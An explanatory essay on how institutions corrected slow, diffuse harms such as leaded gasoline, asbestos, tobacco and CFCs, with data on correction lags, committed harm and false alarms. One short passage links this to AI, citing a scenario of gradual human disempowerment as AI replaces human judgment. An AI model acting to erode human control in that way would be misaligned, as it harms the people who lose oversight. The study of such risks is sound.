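# How Institutions Have Corrected Slow, Diffuse Harms, and What the Record Suggests About AI

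## Slow, diffuse harms and the steps by which institutions correct them

A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, so few victims can tell what caused their injury or have reason to fight it. Air pollution is the most familiar example. Lead in gasoline, cigarette smoke and asbestos (a fireproof mineral fibre that builders once used widely) injured people this way for decades while the products stayed on sale. Governments eventually acted, at least in part, and economists, sociologists and historians have tried to explain why they took so long.

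Suppose a factory stands upwind of a town of 20,000 people, and its smoke damages the lungs of some who breathe it. The factory opens in year 0, but the damage takes about twenty years to show, so the first residents fall ill around year 20. The latency is this delay between exposure to a cause and the appearance of the injury. In year 25 a doctor publishes a report attributing the illnesses to the smoke. This report is the early warning, which means the first credible, documented statement by a qualified observer that a product or practice causes serious harm. In year 40 a regulator makes the factory fit a filter, and the smoke nearly stops. This is a correction, which means an action by an institution that substantially reduces the exposure causing the harm. A fine or a public inquiry would not count if people went on breathing the smoke.

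The correction lag is the number of years from the early warning to correction, here fifteen. A critic of the factory might count from the first illnesses, which gives twenty years, while the owners might count from the study that finally convinced them, which could give two. A lag is therefore hard to interpret without its start and end dates. Some of the harm also outlasts the old chimney, because people who breathed the smoke in year 39 can fall ill as late as year 59. Future injuries from past exposure are committed harm, and they occur even if exposure stops today.

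### Why such harms last

All of this can happen under an honest and competent government. The factory's owners pay for fuel, labour and machinery, but not for the damage to their neighbours' lungs. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders and isn't included in the price an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) also uses the example of a homeowner near a smokestack, and draws the standard conclusion that producers who bear only part of the cost will make more of the product than is good for society as a whole.

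Suppose the smoke costs each resident $100 a year on average, counting illness still to come. That is $2 million a year for the town, and the filter costs $1 million a year, so the filter is worth having. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou suggested taxing polluters by the amount of the harm they do to others. The owners would buy the filter to avoid a $2 million tax. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the two sides could in principle strike a bargain without a tax. Each resident could pay the factory $50 and still come out $50 ahead. But Helbling explains that such bargains need well-defined property rights, low negotiating costs and good information on both sides. Here 20,000 people would have to agree, and most of them do not know what is making them ill. Each resident also has a reason not to pay, because they will breathe the cleaner air anyway if their neighbours pay for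 the filter.

That last difficulty is central to Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a rational, self-interested member of a large group will do nothing to pursue a goal, even one that everyone in the group shares, because each member enjoys a victory whether or not he or she helped to win it, and one person's help hardly changes the odds. This contradicted the common assumption that people with a shared interest will organize to pursue it. In a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of whatever his or her own effort wins, and in a group of a million, a millionth (Olson, 2008, *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics). A resident who spent $20,000 on a lawyer and a medical study would get back, if all went well, $100 a year. The factory saves $1 million a year for as long as it can put off the filter, and can sensibly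 spend a good part of that on lawyers and experts.

Producers also start from a better position because there are few of them. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. In groups that small, a single firm may gain enough from lobbying to do it alone. In the asbestos industry, for example, Johns-Manville came to hold about two-thirds of US sales of insulation containing the mineral, according to Calhoun and Hiller's 1988 sociological study, *Coping with Insidious Injuries*. The advantage is greatest when one industry is defending its own product. Olson acknowledged that business as a whole is also a large group, and that it organizes no better than labour or the professions on broad national questions.

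Taken literally, the theory predicts less reform than has occurred. Legislatures have restricted many products over the objections of the firms that made them, and people pay dues to environmental charities even though they will never get the same value back in cleaner air. Olson's partial answer was that a group already organized for another purpose can turn to politics as a by-product. The asbestos unions are a fair example. Workers had joined them over pay and conditions, and the unions later lobbied for federal limits on dust alongside Irving Selikoff, a physician who had studied asbestos disease.

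The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse. Political scientists have used the scheme widely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012). A clean-air rule for the factory has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. Wilson called this combination entrepreneurial politics, because it usually takes an energetic outsider, such as a doctor, a journalist or an ambitious legislator, to act for people who have not organized. Olson's argument therefore explains delay better than permanent failure, and the length of the delay depends partly on whether such a person comes forward.

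Even a well-organized town can't fight a harm it doesn't know about. Calhoun and Hiller listed four features that can hide the cause of an injury. The injury may appear only after a long latency, affect only some of the people exposed, add cases of a disease that also has other causes, or strike people who live far apart. Asbestos injuries have all four features. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, stays latent for 20 to 40 years. Lung cancer appears sooner, but a worker who also smoked cannot tell which exposure caused it, and the two together greatly raise the risk.

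*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps by which an injury leads to a complaint. The victim must recognize the injury ("naming"), hold someone responsible for it ("blaming") and ask that party for a remedy ("claiming"). Most potential disputes end early in this sequence, so many victims never ask for a remedy. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis, the lung scarring that caused this, became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped regarding the condition as normal.

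Untraceable injuries weaken the courts as well. Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out the effect formally. A firm spends an amount x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)h,

which means spending until the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm that fears only lawsuits minimizes something else:

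x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where q is the probability that anyone sues and y is the firm's total assets. If h is $2 million, the firm can afford to pay it, and victims sue one time in twenty, the firm behaves as though the harm were $100,000. Shavell named dispersed and hard-to-trace injuries, especially in health and the environment, as a reason for q to be low. He proved that when q is low enough, a safety rule does better than liability. The rule has a defect of its own, because the regulator does not know the risk each firm poses and so asks too much of some firms and too little of others.

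Diffuse harms thus tend to end up with regulators and legislatures, which need a kind of evidence that no single victim can supply.

### The five steps

Correcting a slow, diffuse harm involves an early warning, measurement and attribution of cause, a decision, removal of the exposure, and recovery. These steps can overlap or happen out of order. A regulator can act on reasonable suspicion while scientists are still measuring, and one country may make a decision before the early warning has reached another.

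An early warning depends on someone who sees enough exposed people to notice a pattern and is free to publish it. Factory doctors, inspectors and hospital pathologists are well placed to do this, but information can be kept from them. According to Calhoun and Hiller, the outside physician for one Johns-Manville plant reportedly did not know until 1972 that the plant used asbestos. Victims who take their symptoms for ordinary ageing or part of the job may not mention them, so doctors have no complaint to record.

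Measurement and attribution turn a suspicion into an estimate of how many people the product injures and how badly. Researchers need records of how much each person breathed or swallowed, a comparison group with little or no exposure, and enough years for the injuries to appear. Any of these can be missing. A country where everyone breathes the same exhaust, for example, has no clean comparison group. Surveys can also mislead. Felstiner and colleagues pointed out that investigators have to ask about symptoms to tell workers who are unknowingly ill from healthy ones, and that asking may change what the workers notice and how they feel. Producers can exploit these gaps in the evidence, as asbestos executives did when they attributed early findings to "individual susceptibilities" among the workers.

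A decision needs an institution with the legal power to act and enough political support to use it. In the preface to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of fourteen case histories, the agency's director Domingo Jiménez Beltrán wrote that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, soon felt and easy to assign to someone, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, later and more spread out. He thought a lack of political will had mattered even more in these cases than a lack of trusted information. This is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, and the two causes are hard to separate when the firms that oppose a rule also hold the data. Calhoun and Hiller put more weight on information. They wanted data to be better collected and published, and warned that the threat of lawsuits gives managers a reason to keep quiet.

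Officials can also be wrong in either direction. A regulatory false negative is a real hazard that governments left unregulated despite a warning. A regulatory false positive is a hazard that governments regulated but that later evidence showed, with high confidence, not to exist. Fear of false positives is a respectable reason to wait for more evidence, but waiting can become a habit. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a second volume of cases, lists among the reasons for delay opposition from both the scientific and corporate establishments of the day, and governments' preference for the status quo and the short term. For some harms, no institution has the necessary reach. Greenhouse gases, for example, mix through the whole atmosphere, and no authority governs all the countries that emit them.

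Removing the exposure requires a substitute or a way to do without, money for the change, and inspectors to check that it happened. The main obstacle is entrenchment, in which investment, jobs and habits grow around a harmful product and make it harder to remove. By 1934, Johns-Manville was already making 1,400 products, most of them with asbestos. A ban on new sales also does not remove the asbestos already in walls and pipes, which can shed fibres whenever somebody drills into it.

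Recovery takes as long as the body or the environment takes to heal, and it also requires medical care and compensation. Jiménez Beltrán wrote of decades-long "pipelines" of consequences that nobody could shut off. In 2001 he expected many thousands of Europeans to die of mesothelioma over the following fifty years. Compensation can stall when the company that owes it seeks protection from its creditors.

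### The seven cases

Seven products and practices supply most of the evidence on how these steps work.

- Refiners added a lead compound to gasoline to stop engines knocking, and the exhaust lowered children's intelligence and damaged adults' hearts and blood vessels wherever there was traffic.
- Cigarettes cause lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses in smokers and, less often, in people who breathe their smoke.
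- Asbestos products gave off a dust that scars the lungs and causes cancer, chiefly in the people who mined, made and installed them, and about eleven million Americans breathed it at work.
- Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the ozone layer and so let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, in people all over the world.
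- Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for nausea in early pregnancy, left thousands of their children with missing or shortened limbs.
- Prescription opioid painkillers led to addiction and fatal overdoses among patients and among others who got hold of the pills, some of whom moved on to heroin or illegal fentanyl.
- Burning coal, oil and gas warms the planet, which brings dangerous heat, floods and crop losses to people in every country, including many not yet born.

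Thalidomide serves as a contrast to the other six cases. Its victims lived far apart, as the victims of diffuse harms do, but the injury was plain at birth, within months of the mother's taking the drug. Such injuries were otherwise so rare that a few cases in one clinic were enough to alarm a doctor. Comparing thalidomide with the other cases helps separate the delay caused by slow, hidden injuries from the delay that institutions add. Opioids fall in between, because an overdose is sudden but the addiction behind it can take months or years to develop.

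The list includes only harms that somebody eventually traced, and historians who choose cases because correction came late will find delay in all of them. The seven cases are therefore good evidence of where correction stalls, but not of how often it does.

People who study AI consult this record because some of them expect humans to lose control gradually, without a single recognizable disaster that would force a response. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano outlined such a scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). Later writers discuss gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human labour and judgment.

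## How long correction took

Thalidomide left the West German market within two weeks of the first documented warning that it deformed babies. Asbestos stayed on sale in Britain for a century after a factory inspector described the damage its dust did to workers' lungs. The other corrections took between two weeks and a century, or are unfinished.

Several of the dates come from published histories. *Asbestos* (Gee and Greenberg), a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, starts with Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards* (Gee, 2012) quotes a 1925 warning about leaded gasoline from Yandell Henderson, who chaired a medical research board for the US aviation service. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously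 that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* (2022) gives the date of the last national ban, and the European Environment Agency dates the warning about CFCs to 1974. Every other date is the date of the paper, law or decision named beside it.

| Harm | Early warning | Strong evidence | First major restriction | Near-elimination or present state | Lag from early warning |
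|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1925, Henderson | 1970s, Herbert Needleman's studies of lead in children's teeth | 1973, first US schedule for cutting lead | 2021, Algeria's ban; some small aircraft still use it | 48 years to restriction, 96 to near-elimination |
| Cigarettes | 1939, Franz Müller's study of lung cancer patients in Cologne | 1950, large British and US patient studies | 1965, British ban on television advertising | On sale almost everywhere; over a billion people use tobacco | 26 years to restriction; unfinished after 87 |
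| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898, Deane | 1930, Merewether and Price's survey of workers | 1931, factory dust rules | 1999, ban on all types; some other countries still use it | 33 years to restriction, 101 to ban |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | 1985, report of the Antarctic ozone hole | 1978, US ban on most CFC sprays | 2010, deadline for ending production worldwide | 4 years to restriction, 36 to near-elimination |
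| Thalidomide | November 1961, Widukind Lenz's warning to the maker | 1962, further case reports | November 1961, West German withdrawal | 1962, withdrawal in Japan; doctors now prescribe it under strict controls | Under 2 weeks to restriction, about 10 months to near-elimination |
| Prescription opioids (US) | 2000, a federal prosecutor's letter to doctors in Maine | 2006, a government study of rising overdose deaths | 2014, tighter controls on hydrocodone | Prescribing is about half its 2012 peak; illegal fentanyl causes most opioid deaths | 14 years to restriction; unfinished after 26 |
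| Climate change | 1965, report by US presidential science advisers | 1995, second assessment by the UN's climate panel | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | Fossil-fuel emissions remain near their record | 32 years to restriction; unfinished after 61 |

A first restriction may fall well short of correcting a harm. People can still smoke when cigarette advertising is restricted, and the Kyoto Protocol set emissions limits only for richer countries. The British asbestos rules of 1931 covered only part of the manufacturing process and led to two prosecutions by 1968, according to Gee and Greenberg.

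Several of the dates are open to dispute. An Our World in Data article lists Japan as the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely, in 1986. But Japan had already taken lead out of its regular gasoline in the mid-1970s, so the date depends on what counts as a ban. The same article dates the US guidelines on lead content to 1983, ten years after the Environmental Protection Agency announced its first schedule.

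The starting date matters more. Our World in Data says the early worries about leaded gasoline lacked real empirical evidence, and dates the first clinical studies of harm to 1969. Gee points to about fifteen workers who died in 1924 while producing the fuel. Those deaths showed that the additive could kill at factory doses, but not that exhaust was harming people in the street. Japan's ban took 61 years counting from 1925, or 17 counting from 1969.

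Even earlier, Benjamin Franklin complained in a 1786 letter that people had known of lead's "mischievous Effect" for at least 60 years. The European Environment Agency dates the remark to 1818, when the letter was printed. Franklin was writing about lead in general, more than a century before anyone put it in gasoline.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) puts the correction time for smoking at more than 40 years, from the 1940s to the 1980s. That period ends when governments used the evidence to protect public health, which was later than the first law.

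### Where the time went

For lead, about half the correction time went to measuring the harm. The European Environment Agency reports that the leaded gasoline industry held a virtual monopoly on research into its product from 1925 until the 1970s, so regulators had almost no independent results to act on. Most of the remaining decades were spent waiting for governments to start acting. Nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still sold leaded gasoline in 2002, when the United Nations started a campaign against it, and by 2006 none did.

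Measurement was also slow for climate change. Thirty years passed between the 1965 report and the UN panel's finding of a discernible human influence. A treaty followed two years later. Removal has been under way ever since and is far from complete. With cigarettes, too, most of the time has gone to decisions and removal, after the evidence had become strong.

CFCs are unusual because the first restriction came seven years before the ozone hole was reported. The United States banned most CFC sprays based on a chemical argument, and other governments agreed on worldwide limits in 1987. Phasing out CFCs took another 23 years, largely because the treaty gave poorer countries extra time.

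Asbestos went through the steps more than once. A proper survey came 32 years after Deane's report and found asbestosis in two-thirds of the employees with at least twenty years' service. Parliament had rules in place a year later, but they covered only scarring of the lungs. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma. The 1969 regulations still took no account of cancer. Gee and Greenberg describe a trap they call the "latency lacuna". By the time an exposure has had long enough to cause disease, factories have usually become less dusty, so managers can say that the findings apply only to past conditions, a claim nobody can test for another twenty to forty years.

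For opioids, measuring the harm took about six years and deciding what to do took another eight. By then many users had switched to illegal drugs, which a limit on prescribing could not remove. With thalidomide, the delay came before the warning in November 1961. The drug had already been on sale in West Germany for four years, and a lag measured from the warning leaves those years out.

### Harm still to come after a ban

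Suppose that each year of exposure to a dust causes 1,000 deaths, all of them 30 years later. Exposure begins in year 0, so the first deaths come in year 30. The government bans the dust in year 45. The 45 years of exposure will cause 45,000 deaths, of which 15,000 have happened by the time of the ban. The other 30,000 are committed harm. People go on dying at 1,000 a year until year 75, so until then the ban appears to have achieved nothing.

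If r is the number of deaths that each year of exposure causes, L the latency and D the time from the first deaths to the ban, then

total deaths = r(L + D), of which rL are still to come on the day of the ban.

The second quantity does not depend on D. A government that banned the dust on the day of the first death would still face 30,000 more deaths, and each year of delay after that would add 1,000 to the total. It could reduce the 30,000 only by acting before anyone had died, on evidence from animals or from a similar material.

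Assuming steady exposure is optimistic, because exposure grows with a successful product's sales. If exposure doubles every ten years and deaths follow it by thirty years, the deaths doctors see today come from exposure one-eighth as large as today's.

Britain's mesothelioma deaths follow a similar pattern, but are more spread out because the latency varies from about 15 years to more than 60. Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, used death certificates to fit a model of past exposure. Exposure peaked in the 1960s and, by their estimate, had fallen to about 4% of that peak by 2000. Yearly deaths rose from 153 in 1968 to 1,848 in 2001. The paper forecasts about 90,000 deaths between 1968 and 2050, with 65,000 of them (72%) after 2001, compared with two-thirds after the ban in the example.

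The forecast by Hodgson and colleagues now looks too low. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports an average of 2,508 deaths a year from 2011 to 2020, slightly above the top of the range they had predicted for the peak. Deaths fell to 2,146 in 2024. The official figures add up to about 53,000 deaths from 2002 to 2024, so the total will probably pass 65,000 in the early 2030s. Forecasts from the 1990s were too high. They predicted a peak of 2,700 to 3,300 deaths a year among men alone, but the average for men in the 2010s was 2,091. A later model, in the Health and Safety Executive's *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, came much closer, with a predicted peak of about 2,040 in 2016.

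These records also change how we measure Britain's delay. The 1999 ban came too late to explain much of the recent fall in deaths. The Health and Safety Executive cites measurements of asbestos in people's lungs which confirm that exposure dropped rapidly in the 1970s. If correction means a substantial reduction in exposure, it took between 70 and 80 years from the 1898 warning, rather than the 101 years to the ban. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to its 2001 volume emphasizes the delay by setting the 1898 warning beside the 1998 decision to ban white asbestos.

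### What delay cost

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by waiting is for the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg report that a ban in 1965, just after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. It would also have saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) of the 67 billion expected in building and compensation costs. Gee later gave the totals as 56,000 deaths and 61 billion guilders, with the same savings, so at least one pair of totals must contain an error.

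The estimate comes from a consultant's study for Greenpeace Netherlands, a campaign group, although the expected totals came from a Dutch ministry. It is consistent with the British records, since exposure there peaked in the mid-1960s and a ban then would have prevented a great deal of harm. The financial estimate is harder to judge. Gee and Greenberg say that substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and for some uses much earlier, so a ban in 1965 would have left some builders and manufacturers with worse or more expensive materials for a few years. A full account would subtract that cost and also count any fires that asbestos would have stopped.

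Gee and Greenberg put the cost of asbestos disease in the European Union at €400 billion, valuing each of 400,000 expected cancer deaths at €1 million, a figure common in transport studies. This total includes disease that even prompt government action could not have prevented. The number of deaths may also be too high, since Hodgson and colleagues noted that by 2005 death rates in France, Germany and Italy were below the forecasts on which it was based.

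### Harms and successes missing from the record

For the first *Late lessons* volume, the European Environment Agency asked specialists in each hazard to describe the early warnings, the government response, and the costs and benefits. The editors drew twelve general lessons from the fourteen histories. In every one, regulators had done too little about a real hazard (a false negative). The editors also asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but judged none of the replies suitable.

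Of the 34 case studies in the two volumes, the agency counts five in which governments took precautionary action, including France's 1984 ban on tributyltin, a toxic ingredient of ship paint. In three others, regulators moved quickly once people had fallen ill from DES (a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women), vinyl chloride (the raw material of PVC plastic) or the pesticide DBCP. They acted after between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer or, for DBCP, of reduced sperm counts. As with thalidomide, the injuries were rare enough to point to their cause. Much of the delay in the other cases therefore seems to have arisen because the injuries were harder to trace, which would have slowed even a willing regulator.

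Missing cases bias the average lag in both directions. The average is too short because it leaves out harms that have not yet been traced or corrected. A harm that was first reported in 2020 and takes eighty years to correct will not be counted until 2100. The average is also too long because it leaves out quick corrections. A firm that quietly drops a chemical after a bad laboratory result gives historians little to write about. Hindsight also makes early warnings look clearer than they were, because historians remember Deane but forget the inspectors who worried about dusts that proved harmless. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the 2001 volume concede that some of the costly consequences could not have been foreseen.

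### How common are false alarms?

Critics of early action, among them the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that the precautionary principle leads governments to restrict harmless products and so lose their benefits. The principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this complaint in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and two of them returned to it in the agency's 2013 volume. They searched the literature for terms such as "false alarms" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 alleged regulatory false positives, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They then checked each case against reviews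 by international bodies. Where there were none, they used reviews by national agencies, and where those were also missing, they used scientific journals.

They applied the definition of a false positive strictly. The regulator's measures had to be binding, and "high confidence" that the hazard did not exist meant a probability of 67% or more, on a scale used by the UN climate panel. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list the verdicts:

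- 28 cases were real risks.
- 32 were still undecided.
- 11 were alarms on which no regulator had acted.
- 7 were cases where the critics had looked at only part of the risk.
- 6 were trade-offs, in which reducing one risk would have increased another.
- 4 were false positives.

The four false positives were a US programme of vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. The swine flu programme did the most direct damage. The government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived, and by mid-December health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was wrong given what officials knew, since a new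 flu strain had never before appeared without a major epidemic.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, objected that the sorting was biased. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argued that the study labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" for poor reasons, such as treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and say they published their criteria so that others could repeat the work. They remain confident that the number of genuine false positives is small.

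The definition keeps the count low because it requires proof that something is harmless, which is very hard to get. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. Once a product is off the market, few people will pay for studies that might clear it. If 16 of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in all 16, the count would rise from 4 to 20.

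The figure of 4 out of 88 is also not an error rate for precaution, because the 88 are complaints. An error rate would require a count of all the precautionary rules that governments have made, and nobody has listed them. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes a comparison based on a less selective sample of 100 risks, in which neither Europe nor the United States was consistently more precautionary. But that comparison covered how strictly the two regulated, so it does not show how often they were right.

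Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and they wrote for an agency that promotes it. They conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced". Yet one of their explanations for the low number of false positives they found is that regulators already work hard to avoid them. If so, the low number is weak evidence about what would happen under a looser standard of proof, which would presumably produce more. The study is more persuasive about the critics' examples. Critics had listed ozone depletion, global warming and asbestos in schools as false alarms, and rejecting that label doesn't require fine judgments about borderline evidence.

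The harms of a false alarm can also be diffuse. Hansen and Tickner describe them as mainly economic, and point out that better hygiene could achieve much of what irradiation does. But US officials estimated that the benefits of irradiating food would be more than twice the costs, partly because there would be fewer infections. Someone who got food poisoning from untreated chicken during the years of delay could not have known that a regulator's caution had contributed.

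## Measuring harms that no one could see

Researchers can detect a diffuse harm only by comparing groups of people, or the present with the past. Lead, cigarettes and CFCs each made these comparisons difficult in a different way. Lead was in everybody, so no unexposed group existed. Most British men smoked, so smoking did not distinguish lung cancer patients from other men. CFCs appeared to react with nothing, and they did their damage many kilometres above the ground.

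### Lead without a clean baseline

In the 1960s the average American had about 0.25 parts per million of lead in the blood, roughly a third to a half of the level at which doctors recognized lead poisoning. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's chief scientist, called such levels normal because he had found lead even in farmers from a remote Mexican village, but those farmers ate from lead-glazed dishes. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998), lead in Kehoe's chemicals, instruments and laboratory air also raised every reading.

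Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), ran into the same contamination while trying to work out the Earth's age. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the mix of lead isotopes (atoms of lead with different masses) in a meteorite shows how old it is. The samples held so little lead that traces from dust, water or glassware could spoil the result. Patterson therefore built a clean room, filtered its air, purified water and chemicals, and had staff wear gowns and masks. In 1956 he published an age for the Earth of 4.55 billion years, which geologists still accept.

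He then used the same methods to trace the contamination. In the ocean off southern California, he and a colleague found far more lead near the surface than further down, as if it had arrived recently from above. In the winter of 1962–63 they collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen, in northern California. Lead from different ores has different proportions of isotopes, which can help trace its source. Caltech reports that the lead in the snow matched lead in the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles to the south, and in gasoline from San Diego, but not the lead in prehistoric sediments off the coast.

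In a September 1965 paper, Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only "typical", or common in an industrial society. He reserved "natural" for levels people had before they began to mine and smelt lead. No uncontaminated person was available to test, so he estimated the natural level from similar metals. Calcium is about 2,000 times as abundant as lead in soil. Plants and animals absorb calcium but keep out most of the heavier metals, so Patterson estimated, as he later explained in *Lead Pollution*, that the ratio was about 12,000 in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 in uncontaminated mammals. By this reasoning, an adult would naturally carry about 2 milligrams of lead, whereas the average American carried several hundred.

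Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, estimates that city dwellers absorbed about 10 micrograms of lead a day from the air, compared with a natural 0.004, and 20 micrograms from food, compared with a natural 1. Food was the larger source, but absorption from air was about 2,500 times its natural level, compared with 20 times for food.

The weak point was that Patterson had calculated the natural level rather than measured it. He soon found a direct record in northern Greenland, where snow builds up in yearly layers. He and his colleagues found that the snow's lead content was already 25 times the natural level when the Industrial Revolution began. It reached about 150 times the natural level by 1940, then tripled in two decades as traffic grew. *The Health Effects of Environmental Lead Exposure* (Rice, 1990) cites a later estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that modern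 bones held 500 times as much lead as prehistoric ones, which suggests that Patterson's figure of about 100 times was, if anything, too low.

None of this proved that typical lead levels were harmful. Patterson believed that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", but he inferred this from how close typical levels were to poisonous ones, without examining any patients.

### Lead in children's teeth

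Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, looked for the injury itself. Blood tests were a poor way to find it because they show only recent exposure, and the damage might date from years before. Rice describes a study in which young children's test scores at 57 months were related to the lead in their blood at 24 months, but not at 57 months.

Bone stores lead for years, but no one could justify taking bone from healthy children. Baby teeth also store it, and children lose them anyway. In 1972 Needleman reported on 109 teeth from dental clinics in and around Philadelphia. Teeth from the inner city averaged 51 parts per million of lead, and teeth from the suburbs averaged 11, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

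For the main study, teachers in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns near Boston, collected baby teeth from children in the first and second grades. They also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children whose teeth the researchers analysed. Needleman's team then gave a long set of psychological tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. None of the children had symptoms that a doctor would have diagnosed as lead poisoning. The high-lead group's average IQ was about 102, 4.5 points below the low-lead group's. None of 39 other variables could explain the differences in test results, according to *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979). The teachers' ratings supported the test results, because teachers reported distractibility and similar problems steadily more often as lead levels rose.

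Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had received research money from a lead industry organization, objected that Needleman had left out about 100 children and had not adequately accounted for other influences on intelligence, as Education Week (1992) reported. These were reasonable questions about a study that gave the full tests to only 158 children. In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992), Needleman replied that he had set the exclusion rules in advance and that a computer had applied them. The rules excluded children with a head injury, earlier lead poisoning or a home language other than English. The US Environmental Protection Agency had also reviewed the criticisms in the 1980s, and new analyses of the data had confirmed the link between lead and IQ.

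In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for companies in a lead pollution case. His university cleared him in 1992. According to Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, federal investigators also found no misconduct, but they concluded that he had misdescribed his methods and published incorrectly plotted graphs. They told him to publish corrections.

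After that, the 1979 study was no longer enough to make the case for harm, but there was already other evidence. Rice lists studies from Scotland, Germany, Greece and elsewhere that also linked lead to poorer performance, along with some that did not. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven studies that had followed them from birth or infancy. Their paper, *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, reported that IQ was 6.9 points lower at 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood than at 2.4. More than half of the loss, 3.9 points, came between 2.4 and 10 micrograms, a range that doctors had long considered safe.

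### Why five points matter

According to Needleman and Gee, the lead industry dismissed a loss of five IQ points as small. It is small for one child, whose score can vary that much between two tests. Holtcamp (2012) notes in *Brain Tax* that researchers often call such effects "clinically insignificant", which is a judgment about an individual, not a population.

Suppose that IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.3% of children score lower. Now suppose that every child loses five points. The mean falls to 95, and the distance from the mean to the threshold becomes

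(95 − 70) / 15 = 1.67 standard deviations.

About 4.8% of children now score below 70. Among a million children, the number rises from about 23,000 to 48,000. The share scoring above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.0%.

The additional 25,000 children are those who would otherwise have scored between 70 and 75. Their parents and doctors cannot identify them, because thousands of other children have similar scores for other reasons. The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If the loss varied, the result would depend on which children lost most.

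### Gasoline and blood lead

A fall in gasoline lead made it possible to test where the lead in people's blood came from. Between 1976 and 1980, the US government surveyed 27,801 people for the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, and government laboratories measured the lead in blood from 9,933 of them. CDC, the US public health agency, reported that the average fell by 36.7% in four years, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre. It fell in both sexes and in every race and age group. The agency ruled out the season, the choice of regions, the incomes of the people sampled and laboratory error as explanations for the fall.

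Over the same period, refiners cut the amount of lead they put in gasoline by about half. The two declines matched closely, but almost any two quantities that fall for four years will be correlated. An experiment in Italy gave a more direct test. Refiners supplied the area around Turin with gasoline containing lead from Broken Hill, an Australian mine whose lead has an unusual mix of isotopes. According to LEAD Action News, an advocacy group's newsletter, the Australian signature in residents' blood fell by 30% after the refiners stopped in 1979, which suggests that gasoline had supplied about that share of their lead.

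The American figures imply a larger share. If halving gasoline lead caused the whole 37% fall, gasoline must have supplied about three-quarters of the lead in Americans' blood. That is probably too high, because food manufacturers were also starting to phase out lead solder in cans. The Turin figure is probably too low, because people there also ate food from regions where gasoline contained different lead. By either estimate, gasoline was a major source, which was enough to justify removing the lead from it.

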